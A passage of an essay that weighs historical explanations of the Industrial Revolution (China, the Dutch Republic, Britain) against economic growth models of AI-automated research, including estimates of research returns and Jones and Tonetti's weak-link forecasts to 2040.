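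Such exchanges are rare because companies keep their failures secret and academics get little credit for investigating them. AI may make them rarer still. Watt knew his engine well enough to tell a real puzzle from a leaking seal. If an AI tool predicts that a battery material will work and it doesn't, an engineer who relies on the tool may not know whether the theory, the model or a sensor is at fault. Walker proposes a system for reporting failed predictions, like those doctors use to report unexpected drug reactions, so that researchers can look for patterns. Competing firms can also learn together without revealing their data. In a project called MELLODDY, ten drug companies trained shared models on 2.6 billion confidential data points.

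The essay's evidence about AI's abilities is already old. Walker wrote in the spring of 2026, when AI working alone seemed to have stalled on open mathematical problems, though it plainly had not. Mathematics is a poor test of interpretation because software can check a proof. A better test is whether a system notices that an experimental result is misleading. In October, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) described a Google system that designs molecules, tests them with a liquid-handling robot, and uses the results to plan the next round. In one series of tests it seemed to have found a better molecule, but a control experiment showed that the molecule did not recognise its target. The system changed its design rules, and the next round went better.

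This is a small version of Mokyr's loop between science and craft, without a craftsman writing to a chemist. It corrected a rule for designing molecules, a much smaller change than revising a theory of how batteries crack, but it still weakens the claim that AI can only use what people have already published.

### What nobody wrote down

The optimists' best reply to Walker is that AI already joins the two kinds of knowledge. Watt needed Black for the theory of heat, but a language model is trained on both that theory and repair manuals. Koschnick's data suggest such access is valuable. In the mid-eighteenth century, technical works by fellows of the Royal Society drew about 9% more on science than other technical works, and those by members of the Society of Arts, which promoted useful inventions, drew about 13% more. AI could give every engineer and chemist that kind of access.

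But a model can learn only from what somebody recorded. The clockmakers who built the textile mills learned by watching a master and correcting their own mistakes, and little of what they learned survives on paper. A published laboratory method may likewise leave out how hard to shake the tube, because everyone in the laboratory knows. Robots could learn such skills by practice, and several groups had made progress on this by late 2026.

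- AutoDNA, an AI-run laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, coordinated more than 20 kinds of instruments and completed more than 11,000 steps of biological experiments, according to 新浪网's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026). Most earlier systems had a single purpose and simple equipment.
- A Swedish robot scientist called Eve formed hypotheses about baker's yeast, recommended experiments and revised its knowledge in the light of the results, as Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes.
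- At the University of Toronto, AI built its own computer model of a laboratory and then completed real chemical experiments (新浪科技's *多伦多大学团队提出“自建实验室”* (2026) has the details).
- The University of Nottingham has a self-driving laboratory for new materials, reports Attwood (2026), in *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery*.

Several of these accounts come from the people who built the systems, who naturally describe runs that worked. People still supply much of the craft. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that run day and night while graduate students deal with the breakdowns. Google calls its system a research prototype, and its scientists still review the designs, check the procedures and watch the robot.

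History suggests that machines can eventually take over this kind of skill. The first textile machines depended on clockmakers' manual skill, but by the 1820s Manchester was the world centre for machine tools, which shaped metal parts far more consistently than people could by hand. This change took about fifty years from Arkwright's first patent. Laboratory robots may need much less time, because once one robot has learned a task, the others can copy it, whereas every apprentice had to learn it from the beginning.

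Automated laboratories also keep better records than people do. Google's system saves video and a log of every action, including the failures that scientists seldom publish. If companies shared these records, Walker's researchers would have some of the missing evidence. The records would not cover surprises on farms, in hospitals or in factories, where there are no laboratory robots.

AI research may be the field where science and craft can feed each other fastest. Its experiments run on computers, which record failures automatically, and the people who train models also see how customers use them. But the field is short of propositional knowledge. Researchers know many techniques that improve neural networks but often can't say why they work. Even the rules that predict a model's performance from its size came from measuring many models and have little theory behind them.

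In Mokyr's terms, that resembles invention before 1750, and it should slow down once trial and error has used up the promising variations. The estimates of r for AI software come from this trial-and-error stage, so they may not last. Automated researchers could postpone the slowdown by trying far more variations, if they have enough computing power for the experiments. To avoid it altogether, they would have to work out why their methods succeed, as Carnot did for the steam engine 112 years after Newcomen built his.

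## Was any one of these causes enough, or were they needed together?

If trying more variations can make up for missing theory, one condition for discovery can replace another. The lesson for forecasters depends on whether this is true in general. If a larger population was enough to speed up growth in the past, AI need only supply the equivalent of more people. But if growth also needed instruments, open institutions and contact between science and craft, progress will be limited by whichever of these AI fails to supply.

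### What one missing condition costs

Suppose output depends on two equally important conditions, such as researchers and instruments. Both start at 1, and AI multiplies the researchers by 100 but leaves the instruments unchanged.

| How the two conditions combine | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Each can replace the other | (100 + 1) / 2 | 50.5 |
| Middle case | √(100 × 1) | 10 |
| Each is essential | 2 / (1/100 + 1/1) | 1.98 |

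These are the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, which are special cases of the formula that combined researchers with computing power, with σ at infinity, 1 and 0.5 respectively. With the harmonic mean, output can never reach 2, however many researchers AI adds. Economists call a condition that limits output in this way a weak link, and Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have built a growth model around the idea.

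Even if AI supplies most of the conditions, the remaining ones can still limit output. If AI multiplies four of five conditions by 100, output rises about 80-fold when the conditions can replace one another, 40-fold in the middle case, and less than 5-fold when each is essential.

Historians can't observe which rule held in the past, but they can look for societies that had some conditions and lacked others. O'Brien (2013), in *Historical Foundations for a Global Perspective*, applies this test to the idea that belief in a single God prepared Europeans for modern science. Greek and other pagan thinkers observed nature carefully long before this belief spread, so science did not strictly need it. Byzantium and the Islamic world held the belief but had no Scientific Revolution, so it was not enough on its own.

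For industrial growth, we can show that a cause was not enough, but not that it was unnecessary. Neither China nor the Dutch Republic industrialised before Britain, so a cause present in either was not enough on its own. A later country that industrialised without that cause would not show that it was unnecessary, because the country could copy British machines.

### China had almost everything

Joseph Needham, a historian of Chinese science, asked why China had once been so far ahead of other civilisations and why it did not stay ahead. According to Lin's *The Needham Puzzle* (1995), by the fourteenth century private owners held most of China's land, and canals and roads linked village markets into a national trade. The Chinese had invented paper, printing, gunpowder and the magnetic compass. In the late eleventh century they made about 150,000 tons of iron a year, five or six times as much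 per person as Europe. In the thirteenth century they spun hemp on a water-powered machine as advanced as anything in Europe before about 1700. Until about 1300, China also had roughly twice as many people as Europe.

The historian Mark Elvin thought China's large population caused its later stagnation. By the fourteenth century, he argued, labour was so plentiful and cheap that nobody needed machines to save it, and feeding so many people used up the surplus that might have paid for industry. Lin replies that the population halved between about 1100 and the 1390s. Farmland per person rose from 5.5 to 8.7 mu (a mu is about a fifteenth of a hectare), yet labour-saving inventions became rarer. China also had enough to invest, since even in 1933 almost a third of its output was left over after essential needs.

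Needham argued that China's rule by officials kept merchants weak, so scholars' mathematical reasoning never combined with the techniques of skilled craftsmen. Wen-yuan Qian blamed political unity, much as Mokyr credits Europe's division. Lin thinks Needham and Qian both overstate their case. After 1451, rich merchants could buy government posts and academic degrees. The imperial court banned the philosopher Wang Yangming's teachings three times, but his followers still founded hundreds of academies to spread them.

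Lin instead models every attempt at invention as a random draw. Farmers and craftsmen make these draws by accident while they work, so a larger population should invent more, as in Kremer's theory. But as technology improves, fewer draws beat what people already use. Experiments allow many more draws, since one inventor in a laboratory can try as many variations in a year as thousands of farmers in their lifetimes. Lin thinks experiments alone would have given Europe only a single burst of invention, like China's between the eighth and twelfth centuries, and that science matters more because it improves the average draw.

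Suppose the quality of the draws follows a bell curve and the best existing technique is four standard deviations above the average. About one draw in 32,000 will then improve on it. If science raises the average by one standard deviation, about one in 740 will. To produce as many improvements without science, a society would need 43 times as many people.

Lin thinks China did not make this change because its civil service examinations drew away talented people who might otherwise have learned mathematics and experiment. He blames the examinations only for the absence of the new science. They can't explain why the older kind of invention slowed down, because they were already in place during the Song dynasty (960–1279), when Chinese invention was flourishing.

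In *The Great Divergence and the Great Reversal*, Greif, Mokyr and Tabellini explain Europe's lead over China by how people cooperated. People in China relied on clans, whose members shared an ancestor. Europeans relied on corporations such as guilds, universities and self-governing towns, which strangers could join and members could leave. Europe's universities and academies accumulated knowledge, while China's clan schools prepared boys for the state examinations. The column is partly a reply to the historian Kenneth Pomeranz, who argued in 2000 that Europe pulled ahead only after 1750, mainly because it was close to coal and to the Americas.

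The clans make it hard to call any institution simply good or bad for growth. Greif and colleagues say networks of relatives helped China's economy take off after Mao's death in 1976, because people who could not rely on the courts could rely on their kin. Clans had been no substitute for science in 1700, but by the time of the take-off China could import science and technology from abroad.

Even the extent of China's stagnation is uncertain. Its population rose about sevenfold between 1391 and 1848, while its farmland roughly doubled. If labour has a weight of two-thirds in production and technology did not change, income per head should have fallen by about a third. One estimate has income per head falling by 40% between 1020 and 1850, which would leave no room for better technology. But van Zanden and Bolt, in *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national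 accounts*, point out that almost three-quarters of that estimate rests on grain harvests. It leaves out silk, tea and printing, so it probably understates growth. For England, a similarly limited method finds that income per head rose by 50% between 1250 and 1820, whereas a fuller one finds 150%.

Even if Chinese technology kept improving, China had no industrial takeoff. So a large population, printing and skilled craft together were not enough to produce one, at least not quickly. That is a serious problem for any forecast based only on the number of researchers.

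### The Dutch Republic had much of the rest

The Dutch had many of the things China is supposed to have lacked, including self-governing towns, universities, companies that sold shares to strangers, printers willing to publish Galileo, and makers of early telescopes and microscopes.

Income per head in Holland, the richest Dutch province, grew by about 0.2% a year between 1348 and 1807, reaching about two and a half times its starting level. Van Zanden and van Leeuwen (2012), in *Persistent but not consistent*, attribute this to a shift from farming into industry and services, better technology and the substitution of some inputs for others. Growth was persistent but very unstable, largely because Holland depended heavily on international services.

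The sociologist Jack Goldstone reads the same figures as a boom followed by two centuries of stagnation. Income per head in 1800–07 was only 4.4% higher than in the 1590s. *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* (Goldstone 2002) calls this kind of spurt an "efflorescence", and its examples include medieval Europe, Qing China and Golden Age Holland. Van Zanden and Bolt object that Goldstone compares a peak with a low point. When they fit a trend to every year's figure, they find growth in each period, including 0.17% a year from 1649 to 1807.

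I find neither side wholly convincing.

 

The trend method uses more of the evidence, but the middle period runs from 1573 to 1648, so a boom before 1600 could hide stagnation after it. The dispute matters little for forecasters, because on either reading Holland grew very slowly by modern standards and was not the first to industrialise.

Mokyr's distinction between two sources of growth helps to explain why. *'The Holy Land of Industrialism'* (Mokyr 2021) attributes growth before the Industrial Revolution mostly to wider markets and a finer division of labour, and growth afterwards mainly to new technology. Dutch merchants excelled at trade, but the gains from trading more efficiently can run out. When the Dutch did mechanise, they needed foreign skill. Thomas Ainsworth, from a Lancashire textile family, founded the cotton industry of the eastern Netherlands in the 1830s. Allen's argument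 about prices suggests that the Dutch also lacked coal as cheap as Britain's.

The historians Maarten Prak and Jan Luiten van Zanden doubt that there was a Dutch failure to explain. According to a review from AIER, an American economics institute, they see modern growth as developing across the whole North Sea region, not moving from the Dutch Republic to Britain. If they are right, the Dutch case is not a separate test, because Dutch trade and finance were part of the process that led to British factories.

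The evidence on printing is clearer. Presses had spread across Europe by 1500, but van Zanden and Bolt estimate that English income per head grew at a trend rate of only 0.016% a year between 1353 and 1663, or about 5% in three centuries. Any rise in productivity from 1600 may have supported a larger population instead of raising incomes, but printing had clearly not been enough to start growth quickly.

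Ideas also had to be combined with practical skills, though the two could come from different countries. The French chemist Claude Berthollet discovered how to bleach cloth with chlorine, and Scottish chemists spent fourteen years making the method work in a factory. Mokyr thinks Britain led because of its mechanics, and growth continued because of science, which was a European effort. Without science, he argues, the Industrial Revolution would have been one more temporary burst of growth. On this view, the causes were needed at different stages, so a study of how growth started could miss the cause that sustained it.

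### Could Britain have been lucky?

All these explanations assume that Britain went first for a reason. In *Industrial Revolution in England and France* (1975, journal version 1977), Crafts argued that nobody can establish this from a single event. He imagined a regression, a statistical equation for how much each cause contributed to the date of the decisive inventions in cotton spinning. It can't be estimated because the one Industrial Revolution provides only one observation. Some features of England that historians praise might even have delayed the inventions.

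Crafts compared the race to a football match. In the 1932–33 season, Walsall beat Arsenal, a much stronger team, 2–0 in the FA Cup, but that doesn't mean Walsall would have won most of a long series of matches. An early lead won by luck can also grow. If making one decisive invention first made a country more likely to make the next, England could have been far ahead in 1790 without having had the better chance in 1740.

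France and Britain were close in both economic growth and invention. Figures that Crafts reproduces from the economist W. W. Rostow show total output growing 69% in France and 67% in Britain between 1700 and 1780. French inventors came close to anticipating the spinning jenny at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s.

Simulations in *Why England?* give chance a smaller role. Using a model based on the English economy of 1700, the paper estimates a probability below 25% that France would have industrialised faster than Britain. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, particularly that lower birth rates raised English incomes and so made industry more likely.

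Mokyr offers evidence that does not depend on knowing that Britain industrialized first. Continental employers were already hiring British textile workers after the peace of 1714, and in 1756 the French government made the Englishman John Holker an inspector general of manufactures. Both happened before the famous spinning machines existed, which supports the view that Britain had a real advantage in skill. Crafts did not claim that the Industrial Revolution was pure accident, and *Industrialization* (Crafts 2014) reviews the advantages that helped British productivity grow.

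Crafts separates the question of why England was first from why the Industrial Revolution came in the eighteenth century. If inventors in several countries were searching for better spinning machines, somebody was likely to find one before long. Forecasters care more about when a speed-up comes than where, so it matters little to them if luck decided whether England or France came first.

But luck also makes it harder to draw a lesson from China. If a society with every necessary condition had a 10% chance of a takeoff in each fifty-year period, it would still go five centuries without one about 35% of the time.

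### Five causes and very few cases

The world has had at most two or three great accelerations. Farming and the Industrial Revolution are the usual examples, and some would add the Scientific Revolution. They were not independent, because farming fed the towns where scholars and craftsmen worked, and later industry drew on the new science. Countries that industrialized later in the nineteenth century, such as Germany, aren't independent cases either, because they learned from Britain.

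These cases can settle little about which causes were enough. The candidates are people, communication such as printing, instruments, institutions, and contact between science and craft. If growth takes off whenever a particular combination of them is present, that combination could be any of 31. Britain had all five to some degree, so it rules out none. China had people and printing, but growth did not take off there, which rules out three. The Dutch had printing, instruments and open institutions, and growth did not take off there either, which rules out six more. Contact between science and craft is the only single cause among the 22 that remain.

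This conclusion is fragile because it depends on how the Dutch case is classified. Dutch scholars and craftsmen also worked together, as when Christiaan Huygens had a clockmaker build his pendulum clock in the 1650s. Counting that as contact between science and craft leaves 14 combinations, all of which include a large population and at least one other cause. The answer would change again if the Dutch, who numbered about two million but had access to books from across Europe, were not counted as a small population.

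Careful studies of a single cause don't show whether it was enough alone. Dittmar measured the effect of presses on cities, and Hanlon and colleagues the effect of cheap post on citations, each in a setting where the other conditions were already present. Their estimates also can't be added together. If two essential conditions both double, output under the harmonic rule rises from 1 to 2. If only one had doubled, output would have reached only 1.33. Removing either increase therefore removes two-thirds of the growth, and the two shares add up to four-thirds. O'Brien calls the relative weights of skills, instruments and scientific knowledge "immeasurable", which may be too pessimistic for a single industry but seems right for the whole transition.

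### Steady growth is a single case too

Forecasters of explosive growth can fairly reply that sceptics have the same problem. The leading economies have grown at a steady 2% a year for more than a century, but people did the research throughout that time. By Crafts's reasoning, that record is closer to one observation than to a hundred. It is good evidence about next year's growth, but much weaker evidence about an economy with automated researchers.

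A Dutch forecaster in 1700 would have had a longer record to work from than we do. Van Zanden and Bolt's trend for Holland implies that incomes grew about 0.2% a year over the previous three and a half centuries, with no statistically significant break. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected incomes to double by about 2050.

The forecaster would have been badly wrong, though only after being roughly right for more than a century. The reply therefore does not make 30% growth likely, but it means that someone who rejects explosive growth because the historical evidence is thin should not be confident of 2% growth in the 2050s either.

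## What do growth models predict once research is automated?

There are too few historical cases to show whether automated researchers would raise growth far above 2% a year, so economists also build models. Davidson and colleagues simulated an economy in which AI does all the research on software, and growth went to infinity within six years. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, simulated one in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. In 2040, growth is still below 15% a year in the faster of their two scenarios and has hardly changed in the other. Both teams start from an idea production function, and both find that growth explodes once machines can do everything. The teams disagree about how soon machines will learn the last few tasks and how much those tasks will hold back the rest of the economy until then.

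### When software progress speeds itself up

The idea production function, with research effort R and a stock of ideas A, is

g = θ R^λ A^(−β)

If AI does all the research on its own software, and R grows in proportion to software quality A, this becomes

g = c A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, which means that r, or λ/β, is above 1.

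Suppose β is 1. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the one before, so progress continues but keeps slowing down. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use for how long better software takes to double the efficiency of AI training.

| r, with β = 1 | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
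|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 months | 7.8 months | 15.7 months | 7.6 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.5 | 4.5 months | 1.1 months | 6 days | 1.2 years |

At an r of 1.5, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that the equation reaches infinity after 15.4 months. Chan and colleagues accept that r must fall below 1 before then, because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how far software could improve first.

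Whether progress accelerates depends only on r, but how fast it accelerates depends on the gap between λ and β. For example, r would also be 1.5 if λ were 0.15 and β were 0.1. Each doubling would then take 97% as long as the last, and the equation would reach infinity in about eleven years.

### How well do we know r?

Economists can estimate r from past data if technology has grown at a steady rate. Growth stays steady only if the boost from extra researchers exactly cancels the rising difficulty of research, so λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of technology. That makes r the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if software quality doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5.

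Chan and colleagues take their central estimates of r, 1.2 to 1.9, from Ho and Whitfill's 2025 paper *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which estimates r for three subfields of AI research. The 90% ranges are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last is entirely above 1.

Across the three subfields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. At those values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

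A λ of 1.40 looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas American patent data from the 2010s suggest a λ of about 0.5. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take more than three and a half years. That is still very fast, but governments and companies would have over two more years to react.

Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in each subfield. If AI companies have been publishing a shrinking share of their work, the count understates how fast effort grew, and the true r is lower than estimated.

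Another doubtful assumption is that research effort grows in proportion to software quality. This is reasonable when AI becomes cheaper to run, because a company can then run more copies. When AI becomes more capable, Chan and colleagues have to treat a better researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, which they call potentially questionable. Existing estimates of r use training efficiency, which mostly affects capability, and nobody knows whether r is similar for running costs.

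*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it gets from each unit of computing on those tasks. The simple model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper rejects this as implausible. Efficiency acts like population growth in Kremer's theory, while capability is closer to Lin's idea that science improved the average attempt at invention. If efficiency and capability contribute differently, a single r can't describe both.

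Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a further doubt about how much research can go on at the same time. Past values of r come from research communities that grew gradually, not from millions of researchers who started at once. Beyond some number, extra researchers might add nothing because they are waiting for the same results. R^λ would then stop rising while A^(−β) kept falling, so progress would slow even if r had been well above 1.

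Waiting matters for AI because a new model must be trained before it can do research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines how the time between rounds of research affects an intelligence explosion. Training runs for the most advanced models can take three months or more. In the example with an r of 1.5, the third doubling would take only 2.3 months, so companies would have to shorten their training runs or get more than one doubling from each. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could keep improving the same model after its main training, but say it is unclear how far this can go.

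### Two loops that can make up for a low r

An r above 1 is a demanding condition, because AI software has to speed up its own progress with no growth in human labour or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. In practice, better AI could also help engineers design chips, and a richer economy could buy more of them.

Davidson and colleagues model a network of research sectors with two feedback loops. In the technological feedback loop, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. In the economic feedback loop, better technology raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more research. Growth in their model becomes explosive when the two loops together are stronger than diminishing returns.

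Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI does all the research on software, where r is 0.8, and research effort rises by 1%. Software eventually becomes 0.8% better, which adds 0.8% to research effort, which improves software by another 0.64%, and so on. Effort ends up about 5% higher in total, and growth returns to normal. Now suppose AI also does all the research on chips, where r is 0.3. Better chips also add to research effort, so each 1% rise in effort now leads to a further 1.1% rise, and growth explodes, which neither sector could cause alone.

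Before the mathematical paper appeared, Davidson's organisation, Forethought, published *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, which gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. The odds are about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for making more chips. These are judgements rather than measurements, and the likelier loops are also slower. A company can use better software almost immediately, but a chip factory takes years to build.

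Davidson and colleagues got the six-year result from a simple simulation matched to recent trends in AI progress. It assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth would become very fast some time before the equations reached infinity, which is the useful part of the result. The six years start only once AI does all software research, which it does not do yet.

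Davidson and colleagues also considered tasks that resist automation. They found that these don't prevent an explosion if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Korinek, point out that there is no good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would hold progress back.

In their plain-language summary, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues expect output to rise enormously if firms use abundant AI throughout the economy. They think an intelligence explosion inside a few companies would not be enough on its own to produce this growth.

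### If AI did the research and people still did the work

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which AI speeds up growth by helping with production, and others in which it adds a further speed-up by producing knowledge. Automating research might not be enough on its own. Suppose machines do all the research, the economy always spends the same share of its output on them, and r is 0.32, as in the whole American economy. Suppose also that people still do much of the production, and labour's weight is 0.6.

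A 1% rise in output then pays for 1% more research, which eventually makes technology 0.32% better. Better technology raises output by 0.32% directly, and by 0.53% in total once investors have added machines in proportion to the larger economy. The 0.53% pays for more research, but each round is about half the size of the last, so the process fades out.

Growth would explode only if labour's weight fell below r (0.32). This is equivalent to Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, because at a weight of 0.32, doubling all the machines raises output by about 60%.

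If machines did all the production as well, labour's weight would be zero and output would grow in proportion to the number of machines. The growth rate would be

growth = share of output invested × output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of its output, that 5% of its capital wears out each year, and that its capital is worth two and a half times its yearly output. Each dollar of capital therefore produces 40 cents a year, and the formula gives 3% growth. For 30% growth, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.75 a year, more than four times as much.

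That is a lot for today's buildings and equipment. But Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 digital worker, which does an average American worker's job, would easily produce that much. Better technology would raise output per dollar and speed up growth further.

### Weak links in American history

Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on how automation has affected American growth since 1950. In their model, producing anything takes many tasks, and firms use people for each task until machines become cheaper. The tasks are weak links, meaning that doing more of one makes up poorly for doing less of another (the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.3).

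To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one in each period. They call this their "heroic measurement". Deep Research estimated that machines did about 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, on average, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

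Switching a task from a worker to a machine adds almost nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at their respective tasks. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, even with machines improving as fast as they did.

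The best evidence for weak links comes from pay. Between 1950 and 2023, the share of tasks done by people fell from 67% to 19%, but their share of income fell only from 65% to 58%. The remaining human tasks became much more valuable when machines took over the others, as one would expect if the economy still needed all of them. Computers fit the same pattern, since there are far more of them than in 2000, but their share of American income has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0% because each unit of computing has become so cheap.

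The measurements are fragile. In a February 2026 talk, summarised in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Jones and Tonetti credited automation with about half of past growth; their draft a month later put the share at 87%. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines in private business improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, rather than 3.6. Jones and Tonetti caution in the draft that its numbers may change.

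### What infinitely cheap software would be worth

With weak links, doing one task infinitely well can have a surprisingly small effect. Suppose AI could do a group of tasks at no cost and in unlimited amounts. If those tasks now account for a share s of all costs, output rises to

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

times its old level. At a σ of 0.5 this is simply 1/(1 − s). Software is about 2% of American output, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. The table shows how much the answer depends on σ.

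| σ | Gain from unlimited software (2% of costs) | Gain from unlimited office and other mental work (a third of costs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

The formula assumes that the output of every other task stays the same. In practice, people who lost office jobs could move to tasks that machines still couldn't do, and output would rise by more than the formula predicts. Some of those tasks need years of training, so the extra gain would take time.

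At a σ of 0.3, perfectly automating 95% of the economy by cost would make it only 3.6 times as rich. If that took 25 years, growth would average about 5% a year. If AI did it in five years, growth would average about 29% a year, which almost meets the definition of explosive growth, and then slow sharply. Weak links limit the size of the gain, and the pace of automation determines whether it comes from a few years of explosive growth or a few decades of good growth.

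### Two scenarios up to 2040

Jones and Tonetti also ran their model forward. In the model, ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and some of those tasks are in research, which produces more ideas. They take λ as 1 and β as 3 from Bloom and colleagues, so r is one-third.

The May 2026 slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) give newer results than the March draft. In one scenario, AI continues the past pattern of automation in American business, and American income per head in 2040 is about 4% above its long-run trend. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then reaches 13% a year by 2040, when income is about 3.2 times its trend level. Income reaches more than twenty times the trend around 2050, which implies average growth of over 20%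 a year during the 2040s.

The fast scenario has already overestimated growth. It projects 4.7% growth in 2020 and 7.3% in 2030, but actual American growth has stayed near 2%. If it started from today's growth rate, it would take longer to reach 13%, unless AI automated work faster than the computer industry ever did.

A single number, Φ (phi), determines whether growth in the model eventually explodes. It measures how much further output a 1% rise in output eventually brings through more research, better machines and more automation. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, just as software progress accelerates if r is above 1. Jones and Tonetti give a rule of thumb:

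Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43x) / 3%

Here x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. They estimate that x is 1.7% for private business, which gives a Φ of about 0.98, or 0.95 in the full model. For the computer industry, x is about 4% and Φ is about 2.

The business scenario is therefore very close to the line between steady and explosive growth. An x of 1.75% would cross it, and ChatGPT's estimates are not precise to a twentieth of a percentage point. But crossing it would make little difference for a long time. Jones and Tonetti also compared a case where machines eventually learn every task with one where people keep 3% of tasks forever. In the business scenario, the two growth paths look the same for the next 75 years.

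In the full model, growth in the business scenario approaches 19% a year in the very long run, but only because the population grows by 1% a year forever. With a constant population, long-run growth would be zero.

### Why growth could change little, and why risks could come sooner

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) accepts that automating intelligence might speed up growth, which has been roughly 2% a year for 150 years. He expects weak links to delay the large gains, because people still have to decide which hypothesis to test even when a computer makes the calculations easy. His slides also raise the possibility that AI will only keep growth from slowing down. Electricity, engines and the internet may have done that, but they did not speed growth up.

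Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) concludes that AI's effect on total output may look modest for up to two decades, even if AI changes much else. It suggests that AI may improve health more than the growth figures show, for instance by helping researchers find cancer treatments.

Weak links make progress harder, and they also make it easier to do damage. If production needs every link, someone who breaks one can stop the rest. Jones gives the examples of an attacker using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. AI could therefore harm growth long before it adds much to it.

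### Where the two models disagree

Davidson and colleagues model what happens after AI has taken over all software research, while Jones and Tonetti try to predict when machines will take over each task. If the number of tasks that people do falls by 1.7% a year, it halves in about 41 years. At the computer industry's rate of 4%, it halves in about 17. Davidson and colleagues' result requires much faster automation than either rate.

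The effect of their 5% figure depends heavily on σ, which measures how easily tasks can replace one another. If AI does tasks worth 5% of costs outside software and its software becomes infinitely good, output in those sectors has no limit when σ is 1 but rises by only about 2% when σ is 0.3. The explosion therefore needs either tasks that can replace one another fairly easily or an AI share that keeps rising well above 5%. Davidson and colleagues rely on the rising share when they say that fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks.

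The models also treat research differently. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves all machines together, so an advance in AI software gives no special boost to further advances in AI software. In Davidson and colleagues' model, each sector has its own research, and software can advance first and then speed up progress in other sectors. Software's 2% share of output therefore matters much less in their model, because it measures what people pay for software today rather than what software could contribute to research.

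Each of these assumptions resembles one of the causes that historians give for past speed-ups.

| Assumption | Davidson and colleagues | Jones and Tonetti | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where more researchers come from | Better software runs more AI researchers | A fixed share of output pays for research | Larger populations |
| How fields help one another | Research in one sector speeds up research in others | All ideas go into one common stock | Cheaper communication, and contact between science and craft |
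| How a shortage of one input affects the rest | Bottlenecks matter little if automation is fast | Scarce tasks hold everything back | Instruments, and the conditions China lacked |
| How fast machines replace the scarce input | Software research is automated from the start | 1.7% or 4% of remaining human tasks a year | Coal replacing land |

The historical evidence is strongest for the common assumption that more researchers, or better access to ideas, lead to more discoveries. There is also evidence that fields benefit from one another's progress, but not that this effect is strong enough to keep growth accelerating. In Koschnick's data, the gains from combining science and craft were only around 10%.

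The comparison with land is more useful because England did escape its dependence on a scarce input. Land's weight in production fell by almost half between 1760 and 1860. Since 1950, machines have taken over most of American workers' tasks, but workers' share of income has fallen by only about a tenth. Coal and steam replaced land more completely than machines have so far replaced labour, yet English growth still took a century to reach about 2% a year. This favours Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, unless AI can do whole jobs in a way no earlier machine could.

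### Objections to Jones and Tonetti

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts the account of past growth but doubts the forecast. Every part of the model was familiar to growth economists ten years ago, and nothing in it is specific to AI. Coey suggests adding a separate stock of AI ideas that can improve itself, as Davidson and colleagues do for software. AI might also change the idea production function by helping scientists combine earlier work or choose better experiments. But Coey offers no estimates and admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model with them.

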